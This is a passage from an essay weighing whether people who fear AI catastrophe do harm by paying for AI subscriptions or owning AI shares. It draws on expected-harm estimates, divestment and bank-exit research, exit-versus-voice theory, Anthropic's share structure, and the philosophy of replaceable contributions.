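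Recent fundraising makes this plausible. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) received $91.6 billion from its initial public offering and raised another $26.0 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Both sales were at $83 a share, so Anthropic could have replaced a lost $240 subscription by selling three more shares on top of about 1.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that before these sales, Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion. OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026, enough to put off raising more for a while.

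But Anthropic still has most of its investors' money because its customers' payments have covered most of its costs. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $33.2 billion and its operating loss was $1.3 billion, so revenue covered about 96% of operating costs. OpenAI depends more on investors. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Its revenue had reached $10 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, but it was still far from making a profit (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

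The main reply to the claim that fees don't matter is that investors presumably cover OpenAI's losses because they expect customers to pay eventually. If nobody would pay for a better version of ChatGPT than the free one, investors would be much less willing to fund the next model. On this view, a subscription is worth more to the company than the cash because it is also evidence that people will pay. Sacra values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and estimates its revenue at $80 billion a year, a ratio of about 19 to 1. If investors valued a new subscriber at the same ratio, one paying $240 a year would add about $4,500 to the company's market value.

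Anthropic's commitments also make revenue matter in the long run. The company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, counting a credit line, and the share sales brought in $117.6 billion before fees. Together these come to about $264 billion, while its commitments total $895.4 billion. The rest must come from customers, or from new investors who expect future customers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion of infrastructure deals in its original October filing. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

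A higher market value increases what a company could raise, but that may be more than it wants. A small test came in the autumn, with news that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets lowered the company's expected value by only about 4% on the news, partly because traders already knew it had been having difficulties. Within a month the company had raised its $117.6 billion. If the news did lower the share price by 4%, Anthropic had to sell about 4% more shares to raise that sum, at the existing owners' expense. This fits the view that disappointing revenue dilutes owners without affecting development. But revenue still grew by 47% in three months, so the episode doesn't show what a real fall in revenue would do.

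Both sides could be right about changes of different sizes. A small shortfall in revenue might reduce only the owners' returns, while a collapse would cut training. The subscriber would then be like a customer of Richard, the T-shirt printer who always prints more than he needs, and would know that the company is far from any point at which it would cut back. Because the companies publish or leak their accounts, an AI subscriber may even know more about how close the company is to that point than a supermarket shopper knows about chicken production.

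Money can be saved, though, unlike Richard's unsold paper shirts, which fell apart after a month. A fee that Anthropic doesn't receive in 2026 leaves it $240 poorer in every later year, unless it makes up the difference by selling shares, in which case it has slightly less equity left to sell. That would matter if the company ever ran short of money. So the share of the missing fee that eventually comes out of development is very roughly equal to the chance that the company will one day have to cut development for lack of money. A subscriber who puts that chance at 1 in 20 should set this part of *m* at about 0.05, roughly sixty times the break-even value of 0.0008. To get below the break-even value on these grounds alone, they would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the company will never run short. That much confidence seems hard to justify when the company has already promised so much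 spending.

### Does more spending mean more danger?

Even if a fee adds to development, an extra dollar of development may add less danger than the average dollar did. The even split assumes that doubling the money doubles the probability of catastrophe, which can't always be true because a probability can't exceed 1. Someone who already thinks disaster is nearly certain should expect an extra dollar to add very little to the probability.

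Suppose instead that each *doubling* of total spending adds the same amount to the danger, starting from a billion dollars. It takes about eleven doublings to get from there to $2 trillion. If the danger has reached 1 in 8 by then, each doubling has added just over one percentage point, and the next point or so will cost another $2 trillion. The ratio of the marginal to the average effect is then

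1 ÷ ln(2,000) ≈ 0.13.

With a 1 in 20 chance that the fee matters to development, this factor reduces *m* to 0.05 × 0.13 = 0.0065. The expected harm falls to about 0.0008 deaths a year, worth $7,800, still nearly eight times the subscriber's $1,000 benefit. On this curve, the chance of a funding shortage would have to be below about 0.6% for the subscription to be worth having. That is much easier to believe than 0.08%, but it would still need to be justified.

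Alternatively, the buyer's money might only bring forward a catastrophe that was coming anyway. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky explains Budolfson's version of this point, which is about driving. Suppose that storms and floods get worse whenever greenhouse gases reach certain levels, and that one person's car trip takes the atmosphere past such a level. Because so many other people are burning fuel, the atmosphere would have passed that level an imperceptible moment later without the trip. Budolfson concludes that there is essentially no chance that the driver did any harm.

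John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny difference in timing could change where a storm hits or how strong it is. Nefsky thinks this argument fails because the change is as likely to make the storm milder as to make it worse, so the two possibilities cancel out. The same applies to AI, where one person's subscription might change which researcher has which idea and when, but that could as easily prevent a disaster as cause one.

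However, if a catastrophe kills everyone, bringing it forward by even a fraction of a second can mean a loss of years of life in total. Suppose people spend the $2 trillion evenly over four years, all of a $240 fee reaches development, and the catastrophe arrives when the money has been spent. The fee then brings it forward by about 0.015 seconds. Across 8 billion people, that is a loss of nearly four years of life, or about half a year after multiplying by the 1 in 8 chance. This is about a tenth of the 4.8 years implied by the even split (0.12 deaths at 40 remaining years each), but still more than a hundred times the break-even value.

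That calculation is weakest where it adds up tiny losses across many people. Nobody would notice losing 0.015 seconds, and Nefsky denies that a harm too small to perceive must matter morally just because many people suffer it. Someone who agrees will say that the fee has harmed no one. Someone who thinks that giving ten thousand thirsty men a drop of water each is worth as much as giving one of them a pint will disagree, and they can't settle the question by looking at AI companies' accounts.

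The way contributions add up matters much less if something could stop the catastrophe altogether. Nefsky finds a similar exception for carbon. If world leaders act and greenhouse gases peak just as they reach a dangerous level, slightly lower emissions would have kept the world below that level permanently. She thinks this is very unlikely, but possible enough that each car trip has a tiny chance of doing real harm.

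People who fear AI often picture something like a race, in which researchers or governments must find a way to make it safe before it becomes lethal. Suppose that AI will be lethal unless safety comes first, that safety is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next twenty years, and that the lethal date falls within those years. Bringing that date forward by 0.015 seconds then adds about 1 in 42 billion to the chance that it comes before safety. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is an expected 0.19 deaths, more than the 0.12 from the even split. This estimate counts whole deaths, so nobody has to decide what a fraction of a second is worth. It also assumes that the fee speeds up dangerous work without speeding up safety work to match, which a subscriber who trusts a particular company's safety research might reject.

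### How carbon compares

Estimating deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide uses the same kind of arithmetic as estimating deaths per dollar spent on AI, but with far better evidence about the early steps. Burning a litre of petrol releases a known amount of carbon dioxide. Scientists have long records of emissions and temperatures, and people have already died in heatwaves and floods. For AI, it isn't even clear that a payment increases the thing that is supposed to be dangerous, and estimates of deaths per dollar aren't based on any observed deaths.

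Climate damage also has many thresholds at which some flood or drought gets worse, so an extra tonne is more likely to matter somewhere. Broome points out that some of the damage is continuous. As water tables sink, people work harder to get water, and as the sea rises, farmland gradually washes away. He thinks each emission makes these processes very slightly worse for a great many people. Nefsky answers that so many causes may be at work that no single drive changes the outcome, and that a sea a trillionth of a metre higher may do no additional harm. If philosophers still disagree about whether one drive does any harm, even though they know how much carbon it releases, then it seems wrong to be confident either that one subscription does harm or that it does none.

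Nefsky also objects to the whole method of expected harm, and her objection would stand even if the true value of *m* were known. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away for weekends and drives her large car along a scenic road most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, rarely travels, and occasionally drives an old car to the woods to go hiking. If one of Green's drives releases as much carbon as one of Lavish's and gives as much pleasure, the two drives have the same expected harm and benefit, so by this method either both are wrong or neither is. Nefsky thinks most people would want to criticise Lavish but not Green, and the calculation can't justify that distinction.

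The same thing happens with AI. At *m* = 1, a single month's subscription causes 0.01 expected deaths, a loss valued at $100,000, so buying it is wrong both for someone who tries a chatbot once out of curiosity and for someone who pays every month for years. At *m* = 0, neither buyer does any harm. Between the two values, whether a purchase is justified depends on the benefit from each dollar, regardless of what the buyer has already given up. A person who has cancelled nine AI subscriptions has no better case for keeping the tenth than someone who has cancelled none, if it costs the same and benefits them equally.

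## What buying or refusing shares does to a company

Unlike cancelling a subscription, selling a share usually doesn't keep money from the company, because existing shares trade between investors. Any effect of the sale on what the company does therefore has to be indirect.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, consider two ways that selling shares could change a company, through the new owners' votes and through the share price. The new owners will probably push less hard for good behaviour than people who cared enough to sell, so any improvement is more likely to come through the share price.

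### From a sale to a cancelled project

Suppose a share pays $8 a year and investors expect it to do so forever. At $100, it returns 8% a year. When people who object to the company sell, they need buyers, and investors who were content with what they already owned will want a discount. If the price falls to $99, the same $8 is a return of about 8.08%.

That return is the company's cost of capital: the return it must offer investors, and therefore the least a new project must be expected to earn to be worth funding. After the sale, a data centre expected to earn 8.05% is no longer worth building. This is true even if the company has plenty of cash, because it could do better for its owners by buying back its own shares, which have an expected return of 8.08%. If the cost of capital rises far enough, the company turns down more projects and grows more slowly.

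Money for new shares or loans goes directly to the company, without these steps. Investors paid $93.5 billion for shares in Anthropic's November offering. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold at the same time, so the company received 98 cents of each dollar, before fees. The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Someone who bought at that price paid $14 a share more than buyers in the offering, and Anthropic received none of the money.

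### Half a basis point

How far divestment raises the cost of capital depends on the discount other investors want. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate it with a standard model in which investors like high returns and dislike risk. Some investors refuse to own "dirty" companies, so the rest have to own all of those companies' shares. The gap between the cost of capital of dirty and clean companies then widens by approximately

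6% × *V* × *γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²).

The 6% is the extra return that shares have historically paid over safe assets. *V* is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's value. The larger it is, the more dirty shares other investors have to absorb, and the bigger the discount. *γ* (gamma) is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse dirty shares. If it is 2%, everyone else has to hold about 2% more of those shares than before, and if it is half, they have to hold twice as many. *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the returns of dirty and clean shares. If the two always rose and fell together, *ρ* would be 1 and the effect would be zero, because investors would swap one for the other without a discount.

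Berk and van Binsbergen took their inputs from the American market. They counted a company as dirty if it was in a broad FTSE index of American shares but not in FTSE4Good, a version that selects companies on social and environmental grounds. Dirty companies made up 27% of the market's value, and the correlation between the groups was 0.93. Socially conscious funds held a little under 2% of the money in mutual funds. The result is

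6% × 0.27 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%,

or 0.44 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. A project that had to earn 8% would now have to earn 8.0044%. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that this is too small to change what companies do, and that socially conscious investors would need to own more than 80% of the market to have a substantial effect. At exactly 80%, the formula gives about 88 basis points, or nearly one percentage point.

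This differs from the inefficacy objection because the problem is that all the refusals together achieve very little, not that an individual investor is too small to count. In the formula, one more refusal has more effect than the average refusal, by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*), which is 1.02 when 2% of investors refuse and 5 when 80% do. A finance director who works with a round 8% will usually ignore half a basis point, but, as with the crates of chickens, it will occasionally decide a project, so the effect on total investment is very small rather than zero.

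Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in the share prices of companies that joined or left FTSE4Good between 2002 and 2021. Joining raised a company's share price by 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance. Spread over, say, 25 years of expected payments, that would be about one basis point a year. The result agrees with the formula, but it is weak evidence about what a large campaign could do. The biggest fund following this family of indexes had $12 billion in 2021, in a stock market worth $50 trillion, so very little money moved when a company joined or left.

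### What changes when the target is AI

Nobody has measured these inputs for people who refuse AI shares, but most would probably differ from Berk and van Binsbergen's. AI companies make up a large part of the stock market, which raises *V*. Their shares respond to the same news about chips and models, so they are probably a worse substitute for the rest of the market than a mixed group of dirty companies, which lowers *ρ*. AI shares also tend to be more volatile than the market. The full formula multiplies the effect by the square of the target's volatility relative to the market's, but the short formula leaves this out because Berk and van Binsbergen's dirty shares were about as volatile as the market. On the other hand, people who exclude AI from their savings on moral grounds must own far less than 2% of the market.

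The first three rows of this table are Berk and van Binsbergen's own. The AI rows use made-up but plausible inputs.

| Target | *V* | *ρ* | Volatility relative to market | *γ* | Rise in cost of capital (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies outside FTSE4Good | 27% | 0.93 | 1 | 2% | 0.44 |
| Companies that no socially conscious fund owns | 18% | 0.80 | 1 | 2% | 0.79 |
| Companies outside FTSE4Good, highest estimate of *γ* | 27% | 0.93 | 1 | 33% | 10.6 |
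| AI companies | 40% | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| AI companies | 40% | 0.80 | 1.5 | 2% | 4 |
| AI companies | 40% | 0.80 | 1.5 | 33% | 96 |

So few people refuse AI shares today that the effect would be even smaller than for ordinary dirty companies. But a large movement against AI shares would have much more effect than one against those companies. If these inputs are about right, a third of investors refusing AI shares could affect AI companies as much as 80% refusing dirty shares would affect dirty companies.

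The same figures give a rough estimate of one investor's effect. Someone with $100,000 spread across the whole market would own $40,000 of AI shares. If share prices fall by 25% for each percentage point added to the cost of capital, swapping those shares for others would reduce the combined value of AI companies by about $19,000. With the published inputs, the same investor would sell $27,000 of dirty shares and reduce those companies' value by about $1,500. These estimates are somewhat too high because part of the widening gap comes from clean shares rising in price.

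A fall in value reduces the cash a company raises only when it sells new shares. The new shares Anthropic sold in November came to about 8% of its value. If every AI company sold new shares on that scale, the $19,000 fall would mean the industry raised about $1,500 less, or roughly 4 cents for each dollar of AI shares the investor gave up. Most established companies sell new shares worth a far smaller percentage of their value.

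### When banks stopped lending to coal

Many large banks have tried a more direct method, promising to limit or end their lending to coal companies. Green and Vallee (2025), in *Measurement and effects of bank exit policies*, tested whether these promises worked. A coal company may borrow less because it wants less money, so they compared different banks' lending to the same company in the same year. Banks with strict policies lent significantly less than banks with weak policies or none, a difference that falling demand from the company couldn't explain.

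They then measured each company's exposure by which banks it had used before the policies existed, and by how early and how strictly those banks later restricted lending to coal. Companies rarely change banks, since a new lender has to learn about their business from scratch. A company whose banks later became strict therefore lost credit for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects.

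Green and Vallee found in their 2024 working paper that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a fairly ordinary difference between two coal companies, cut yearly borrowing by 20%. The effect was larger for small companies, mining companies and those that did little besides coal. They found little sign that companies made up the loss by borrowing from other lenders or selling shares. The exposed companies shrank. They were also more likely to close coal power plants after the 2015 Paris climate agreement, and the plants they kept open emitted less. In the published version, Green and Vallee estimate that the policies have reduced emissions by 0.62 gigatons of carbon dioxide equivalent, about what 12.5 million petrol cars emit over their lifetimes.

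That total is a rough extrapolation and is less certain than the fall in borrowing. Companies that used the strict banks might also have declined anyway. Green and Vallee reduce this worry by comparing companies within the same country and year. They also found that earlier trends in a bank's coal business didn't predict its policy. The finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, noticed a change too. In 2020 he described the company's banking relationships as strong, but by 2023 he was saying that it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding".

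Selling shares barely affects dirty companies, while refusing loans has closed power plants. Both findings can be true because the coal policies differed from ordinary divestment. The banks that adopted them had been providing 60% of the coal industry's debt, whereas Berk and van Binsbergen's calculation involved about 2% of investors. Putting 60% into their formula would raise the answer from 0.44 to about 33 basis points, even if loans were as easy to replace as shares. Loans are harder to replace, because anyone can buy a listed share in seconds, but few banks know enough about a particular mine to lend to it, and many lend only in certain regions. Refusing a loan also denies the company new money.

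Green and Vallee give examples of lenders leaving, or saying they would, without much effect. When American officials pressed a small set of banks to drop certain kinds of business, the borrowers found other lenders. Some banks also announced that they would stop financing mountaintop removal, a destructive way of mining coal, but apparently went on lending as before. Exit works only if enough lenders actually stop lending and the target depends on outside money that it can't easily replace.

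AI companies depend on outside money, as Anthropic's spending commitments show, but they have had little trouble finding it. Their suppliers may be their nearest equivalent to the banks that finance coal. Five of the seven companies in Anthropic's private share sale already sell it chips or computing power, directly or through partners, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), and some have also promised it financing. If a few of these suppliers refused to provide chips or credit, replacing them would be much harder for Anthropic than replacing the same amount of money from ordinary shareholders. But the suppliers profit from AI's growth, so they have little reason to refuse.

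### Voting instead of leaving

An investor who objects to a company could also keep the shares and try to change it. Economists call leaving "exit" and trying to change the company from within "voice". *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a model where each company can be clean or dirty. A dirty company does harm worth *h* to the public and can become clean at a cost of *δ* (delta). It should become clean if *h* is greater than *δ*. Each person gives other people's welfare a weight *λ* (lambda), where 0 means being purely selfish and 1 means caring about strangers as much as oneself.

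Suppose becoming clean would cost a company $100 million and spare the public $150 million of harm, a net gain of $50 million. Each shareholder votes as if their own vote would decide the matter. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100 from the change. They vote for it if *λ* × $50 million is more than $100, where *λ* is how much they care about other people relative to themselves, so a *λ* just above one 500,000th is enough. If most shareholders care even that little, the company becomes clean whenever it should. The result also holds when people vote on all their companies at once, because the benefits grow along with the costs.

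Large shareholders are less likely to vote for the change in this model. Someone with 10% of the company would lose $10 million, so they would need a *λ* above 0.2 to vote for it. Managers with a lot of stock also need a higher *λ*. Broccardo and colleagues think small shareholders have the best incentives, although corporate law tends to treat them as too ignorant or too fixated on single issues to be trusted with such decisions. They suggest mutual funds that attract socially responsible savers by promising to study every proposal and vote accordingly, since that work isn't worth any one small shareholder's time.

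Exit requires much more of people. Divestment lowers a dirty company's share price, and a boycott lowers its profits and so its value. Either way, some managers will find that becoming clean pays. But lower prices also lead investors and customers who don't care about the harm to buy more, so if 10% of people leave, fewer than 10% of companies become clean. The size of this rebound depends on how much risk other investors will take, or on how much more of the product other customers want. For example, an AI company that lost subscribers might raise the usage limits for those who remain, who would then use more.

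Because of the rebound, only people who care a great deal have reason to leave. In the model, nobody leaves unless the most responsible people would be willing to pay most of the clean-up cost themselves. In the example above, that requires a *λ* of roughly a third or more, compared with one 500,000th for voting. Broccardo and colleagues find that nobody leaves unless the harm is extreme when *λ* is at about the level people show in experiments. They also assume that everyone knows who has left and that people who leave can commit to staying away. Without those assumptions, exit has even less effect.

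Exit can also make things worse. Suppose the harm is only $80 million and becoming clean still costs $100 million. Responsible shareholders would vote against the change because it wastes $20 million. But in the model, a person's reason to join an exit isn't simply tied to the overall benefit of cleaning up, so enough people might still leave to force the change. A real-world example would be a boycott that shuts down a useful and fairly safe product.

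When most shareholders are selfish, voice fails completely and exit is more effective, though neither usually gives the best outcome. Broccardo and colleagues also acknowledge that exit campaigns can change what people care about, but a campaign can do this as easily for a bad cause as for a good one.

Everyone in the model knows *h*, which makes it a poor fit for AI in one respect. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about how dangerous it is, not how much to care. If most shareholders are kind and responsible but think the danger is slight, they will vote to continue, just as a selfish majority would. A worried minority will then lose the vote, and its remaining options are persuasion and exit.

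### Shares without much of a vote

Shareholders also need votes to exercise voice, and at some AI companies the public shareholders' votes can rarely change an outcome. Broccardo and colleagues mention Facebook, now Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock in Anthropic's October filing, of which the public could buy only Class A. A single Class F share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, and all the Class A shares together have the other 49.9%. Anthropic warns Class A holders in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

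Four of the seven directors aren't up for that vote, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with its own special share, elects them. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their Class N shares have votes only where the law requires it. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers instead have rights through their contracts, such as conditions on when it can draw the financing they have promised. A large lender or landlord may therefore have more influence than a large shareholder.

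The public's votes could still matter in two situations. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. And the Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Public shareholders would then help elect three directors, but the trust would still choose the other four.

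By the logic of the exit and voice model, this might not be a bad arrangement. The trust's share gives it no claim on profits, so it loses nothing if safety is expensive. Each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares at the time of the filing, a little over 1% of the company. In the earlier example, an owner with 1% would lose $1 million and need a *λ* of only about 0.02 to vote for the change. A worried investor might reasonably trust the people in control more than a public majority that mainly wants growth. But the investor would have no influence over them, and no way to remove them if they proved untrustworthy.

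Anthropic's share structure is part of a trend. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Shareholders have a better chance of influencing companies like Microsoft and Nvidia, where each share has one vote and no founder holds a majority, though a resolution there would still need the support of the big fund managers.

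### An index fund, a public offering and an early round

An index fund mostly buys existing shares, so it affects AI companies through their cost of capital, and even the direction of that effect is uncertain. Kontz and Hanson (2025), in *The Real Cost of Benchmarking*, studied companies that entered major indexes. Money flowing in and out of index funds made these companies' shares move more closely with the whole market. Managers took that as a sign of greater risk, assumed that their cost of capital had risen, and invested less. If the same is true of AI companies, index funds reduce their investment, which is the opposite of the usual worry.

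If the usual worry is right, the amounts are small but may not be negligible to someone who thinks AI could kill everyone. The investor with $40,000 in AI shares adds at most about $1,500 to the industry's cash. The critic of the AI fiction contest estimated one expected death per $2,000, which implies 0.75 deaths if every dollar does average harm. Adjusting for easily available funding and diminishing returns, as for the subscription, multiplies this by 0.0065 and leaves about 0.005 deaths, valued at some $50,000. With the published inputs, the value would be closer to $4,000, and lower still for companies that rarely sell new shares. A change too small for a finance director to notice can still be large compared with the investor's sacrifice in choosing a fund without AI companies, which might be little more than losing some diversification and paying a higher fee. The investor also gives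 up the fund's votes, but the fund's manager usually casts those anyway.

A purchase at a public offering is different because the company gets the money. Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares for $8,300 sent it about $8,100. But the company would probably have sold those shares to somebody else. The stronger evidence for this is that people were paying $97 the next day for shares that had just sold for $83, so another buyer would have been easy to find. Investors had also ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). That figure may not mean much, because investors routinely ask for more than they want, expecting to get only a fraction, and the orders aren't binding. Kedrosky (2026), who once bid for the entire Facebook offering, explains this in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription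 Myth*.

If so, the order mattered only by adding to demand. Total demand certainly helped Anthropic, which set its price above the range it had first suggested, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Each extra dollar on the price brought in $1.4 billion across the two share sales. But one order's expected contribution to that is probably similar to the effect of buying existing shares just before the company raises money. At 4 cents per dollar, the $8,300 order added about $330. When new shares are easy to sell, buying on the primary market has nearly the same effect as buying on the secondary market, even though only primary purchases send money directly to the company.

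Even very large share purchases can add less money than they seem to. Google paid about $10 billion in the private sale, and in return the financing Anthropic could later request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion also counted towards an earlier promise. Nearly half of the $26 billion had therefore already been on offer, though Anthropic got the money sooner and without having to meet the original conditions.

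In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz answered the question of whether people who fear AI should invest in AI companies: "Not if the company could plausibly be funding constrained". He reasoned that investment gives such companies more money and more ambition. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which he thought had so much cash that their share prices hardly affected their funding. Evidence from coal supports this distinction, since losing lenders hurt coal companies that couldn't replace the money.

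The word "plausibly" makes the rule strict. About $71 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, far less than it has available, so it is in no immediate danger of running short. But its total commitments are more than three times what it has available, and a shortage within a few years is plausible. The rule would therefore exclude Anthropic's shares, whether bought in the offering or from another investor. It might be too strict about shares bought from another investor, because buying them does little for a company that won't need money for years, though it does more just before a large share sale. The exception for big technology companies also needs checking from time to time, since a company that spends heavily enough on data centres can use up its cash.

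An investor can make the most difference in an early private round. A start-up has no market price, few people know enough to judge it, and one cheque may pay for a large part of its first year. Green and Vallee found the biggest effects among small companies, and Mowshowitz's rule excludes almost any start-up. By Berk and van Binsbergen's reasoning, it also matters why the company needs this particular investor. Funding a project that nobody else would fund makes it happen, but if an investor refuses one that looks profitable, others will usually fund it. A well-known AI researcher starting a company may have many willing investors, so a worried person who joins the round may add far less to the company's funding than the amount of the cheque.

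Early investors can also ask for things that later ones can't, such as a seat on the board or a say in the company's charter. They have to get these terms in writing before paying, while the founders still need the money.

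## If I don't, someone else will

A founder with several willing backers loses little when one refuses, because another will invest instead. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) distinguishes this reason why a refusal makes no difference from the one in the chicken debate. Even a $20 subscription may add something, but a $100 million investment adds nothing if someone else would have put the same sum into the same company on the same terms. Philosophers call this pre-emption, meaning that one person's act takes the place of a similar act that would otherwise have happened.

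Kagan's reply to the inefficacy objection doesn't help with a fully replaceable act, because it relies on a small chance of a large effect. Even if the act is certain to set off something large, the same thing would have happened without it, so its expected effect is zero however much is at stake.

Carbon dioxide emissions can work this way too. If people are going to burn all the world's oil eventually, a driver who stays at home only leaves more for others. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, where the government issues a fixed number of permits to emit, a customer who buys less frees up permits for other companies. Some environmentalists buy permits and destroy them for this reason. Venkatesh doesn't think replacement is ever complete in practice, since some oil may stay in the ground and burning it more slowly may do less harm. But saving a tonne of emissions probably reduces the world's total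 by less than a tonne. John Broome estimates the expected harm of a drive in a large car at about a dollar. If other people would burn 40% of the petrol the driver saved, the expected harm would be about 60 cents.

### The bandits and the chemist

Jonathan Glover discussed both excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover thought it absurd to call the second raid harmless. He argued that if a hundred unnoticeable losses add up to a noticeable harm, each counts as a hundredth of that harm, so a bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred people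 does as much harm as one who takes a whole lunch.

That answers the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, but not the excuse that someone else would make it anyway. If a bandit stays at home and the gang recruits someone else, the villagers lose just as many beans. Glover thought that people who judge acts by their results sometimes have to accept this second excuse, but that it is used too readily because people forget side effects, such as making it easier for the next person to join in. He was also wary of refusing on principle whatever the results. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person might have to let lies rule the world, but would not help them do it. Glover worried that someone who always acts on this cares more about their own innocence than about the people who suffer.

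Bernard Williams challenged this reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a young chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster. Taking the job would therefore support George's family and slow the weapons down, so utilitarians have to say that he should obviously take it. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and that even someone who agreed with it shouldn't find it obvious. He believed that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. In his view, George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments his life is built around, and expecting him to drop it because of what another chemist would do treats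 him as a channel for producing good results and ignores his integrity.

Utilitarians can accept the verdict that Williams disliked, which is that George should take the job. His distress matters, but the people whom a keener chemist's weapons might kill have more to lose. Utilitarians can also agree that George's reluctance is a good trait, since fewer weapons get made where chemists hate making them, and still think he should overcome it this time.

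They can question the facts as well. Williams stipulated that the rival would take the job, but real employers can't usually promise that. Suppose George would do 60 units of harm in the job, the rival would do 100, and *q* is the chance that the rival gets the job if George turns it down. By accepting, George changes the expected harm by

60 − 100 × *q*.

Accepting reduces the harm only if *q* is above 0.6. Venkatesh points out that these considerations can cancel out, because the rival might not take the job but might be more dangerous if he did.

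If George takes the job, his rival may find one at another weapons laboratory, and George will then have added a chemist to the field without removing one. To know what he has changed, George would have to follow the chain of vacancies until it reached someone who would otherwise have worked on something harmless.

### How much gets replaced

Call the share of a contribution that other people would have made up the replacement rate, *R*. What a contribution really adds is then

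amount contributed × (1 − *R*).

If *R* is 1, a contribution adds nothing. If *R* is 0.4, a contribution of $1,000 adds $600. If one person's money attracts more from others, *R* is negative and the contribution adds more than its own size. Replacement is therefore one factor that can push the marginal ratio *m* down towards 0.

The critic who put the price of an expected death at $2,000 and the person defending the AI fiction contest disagreed about whether *R* was positive. The defender said that if one person invests, AI companies will raise less from everyone else, so they will end up with only slightly more money, on slightly better terms. The critic thought investment works the opposite way. If one person puts in a dollar, a friend is encouraged to do the same, and the company can borrow another two dollars against their money. On those figures, the first dollar brings the company four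 dollars in total, so *R* is −3.

A new investor pushes up the price of a stake, which makes it a worse deal for everyone else, but can also tell others something about the company's quality. The second effect should be strongest when a trusted investor backs a start-up that few people know how to judge. It should be close to zero when an ordinary saver buys an index fund, because nobody learns anything from that. The critic partly accepted this for shares bought on the open market. The critic's *R* of −3 also can't hold for every dollar, or each investment would set off an endless chain of larger ones. Some of the money that follows a trusted investor into one AI start-up would otherwise have gone to another.

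For products, supply and demand give a reason to expect partial replacement. Suppose companies rent out 1,000 hours of computing power a day at $10 an hour. Each time the price falls by a dollar, sellers offer 60 fewer hours and every group of buyers together wants 40 more. Now people who fear AI, who were buying 100 of those hours, stop. At $10 there would be 100 hours left over, so the price drops. At $9, sellers offer 940 hours, and the remaining buyers, who used to take 900, want 940. The refusal has removed 60 hours from production, and other people have taken the other 40:

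*R* = 40 ÷ (40 + 60) = 0.4.

Replacement would be complete only if sellers offered the same 1,000 hours at any price, or if other buyers would take any amount at the slightest discount. It would be zero if other buyers bought the same amount whatever the price, or if sellers would rather cut output than accept even a slightly lower price. Most markets are somewhere in between. Farms raise an estimated 0.76 extra chickens for each extra one people want to buy, which implies an *R* of 0.24.

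*R* also depends on how long sellers have to respond. An AI company can't return its chips when a subscriber leaves, but it can let other customers use them more or use them to train its next model. In the short run, then, *R* could be close to 1, and leaving might even free up computing power for the work the subscriber fears. Over several years, though, the company decides how many chips to order. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that these orders depend on expected revenue. According to Fortune (2026), he said that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company, and The Decoder reports him saying that being off by a year could mean bankruptcy. A company this worried about ordering too much should order less when it expects fewer customers, so full replacement is unlikely in the long run, at least while customers' money pays for a large part of the computing.

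### Money that doesn't care

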